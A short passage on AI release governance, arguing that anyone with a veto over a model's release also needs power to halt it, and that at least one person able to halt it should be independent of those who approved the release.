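Giving several people a veto over releases does not help with halting a model unless each of them can also stop it. A project could make one person accountable for releases, give a few others a veto, and let any of them halt the model, subject to later confirmation. At least one of them should have had no part in approving the release, because the person who signed it is the most likely to hear about a problem first and has the most to lose by admitting that the release was a mistake.
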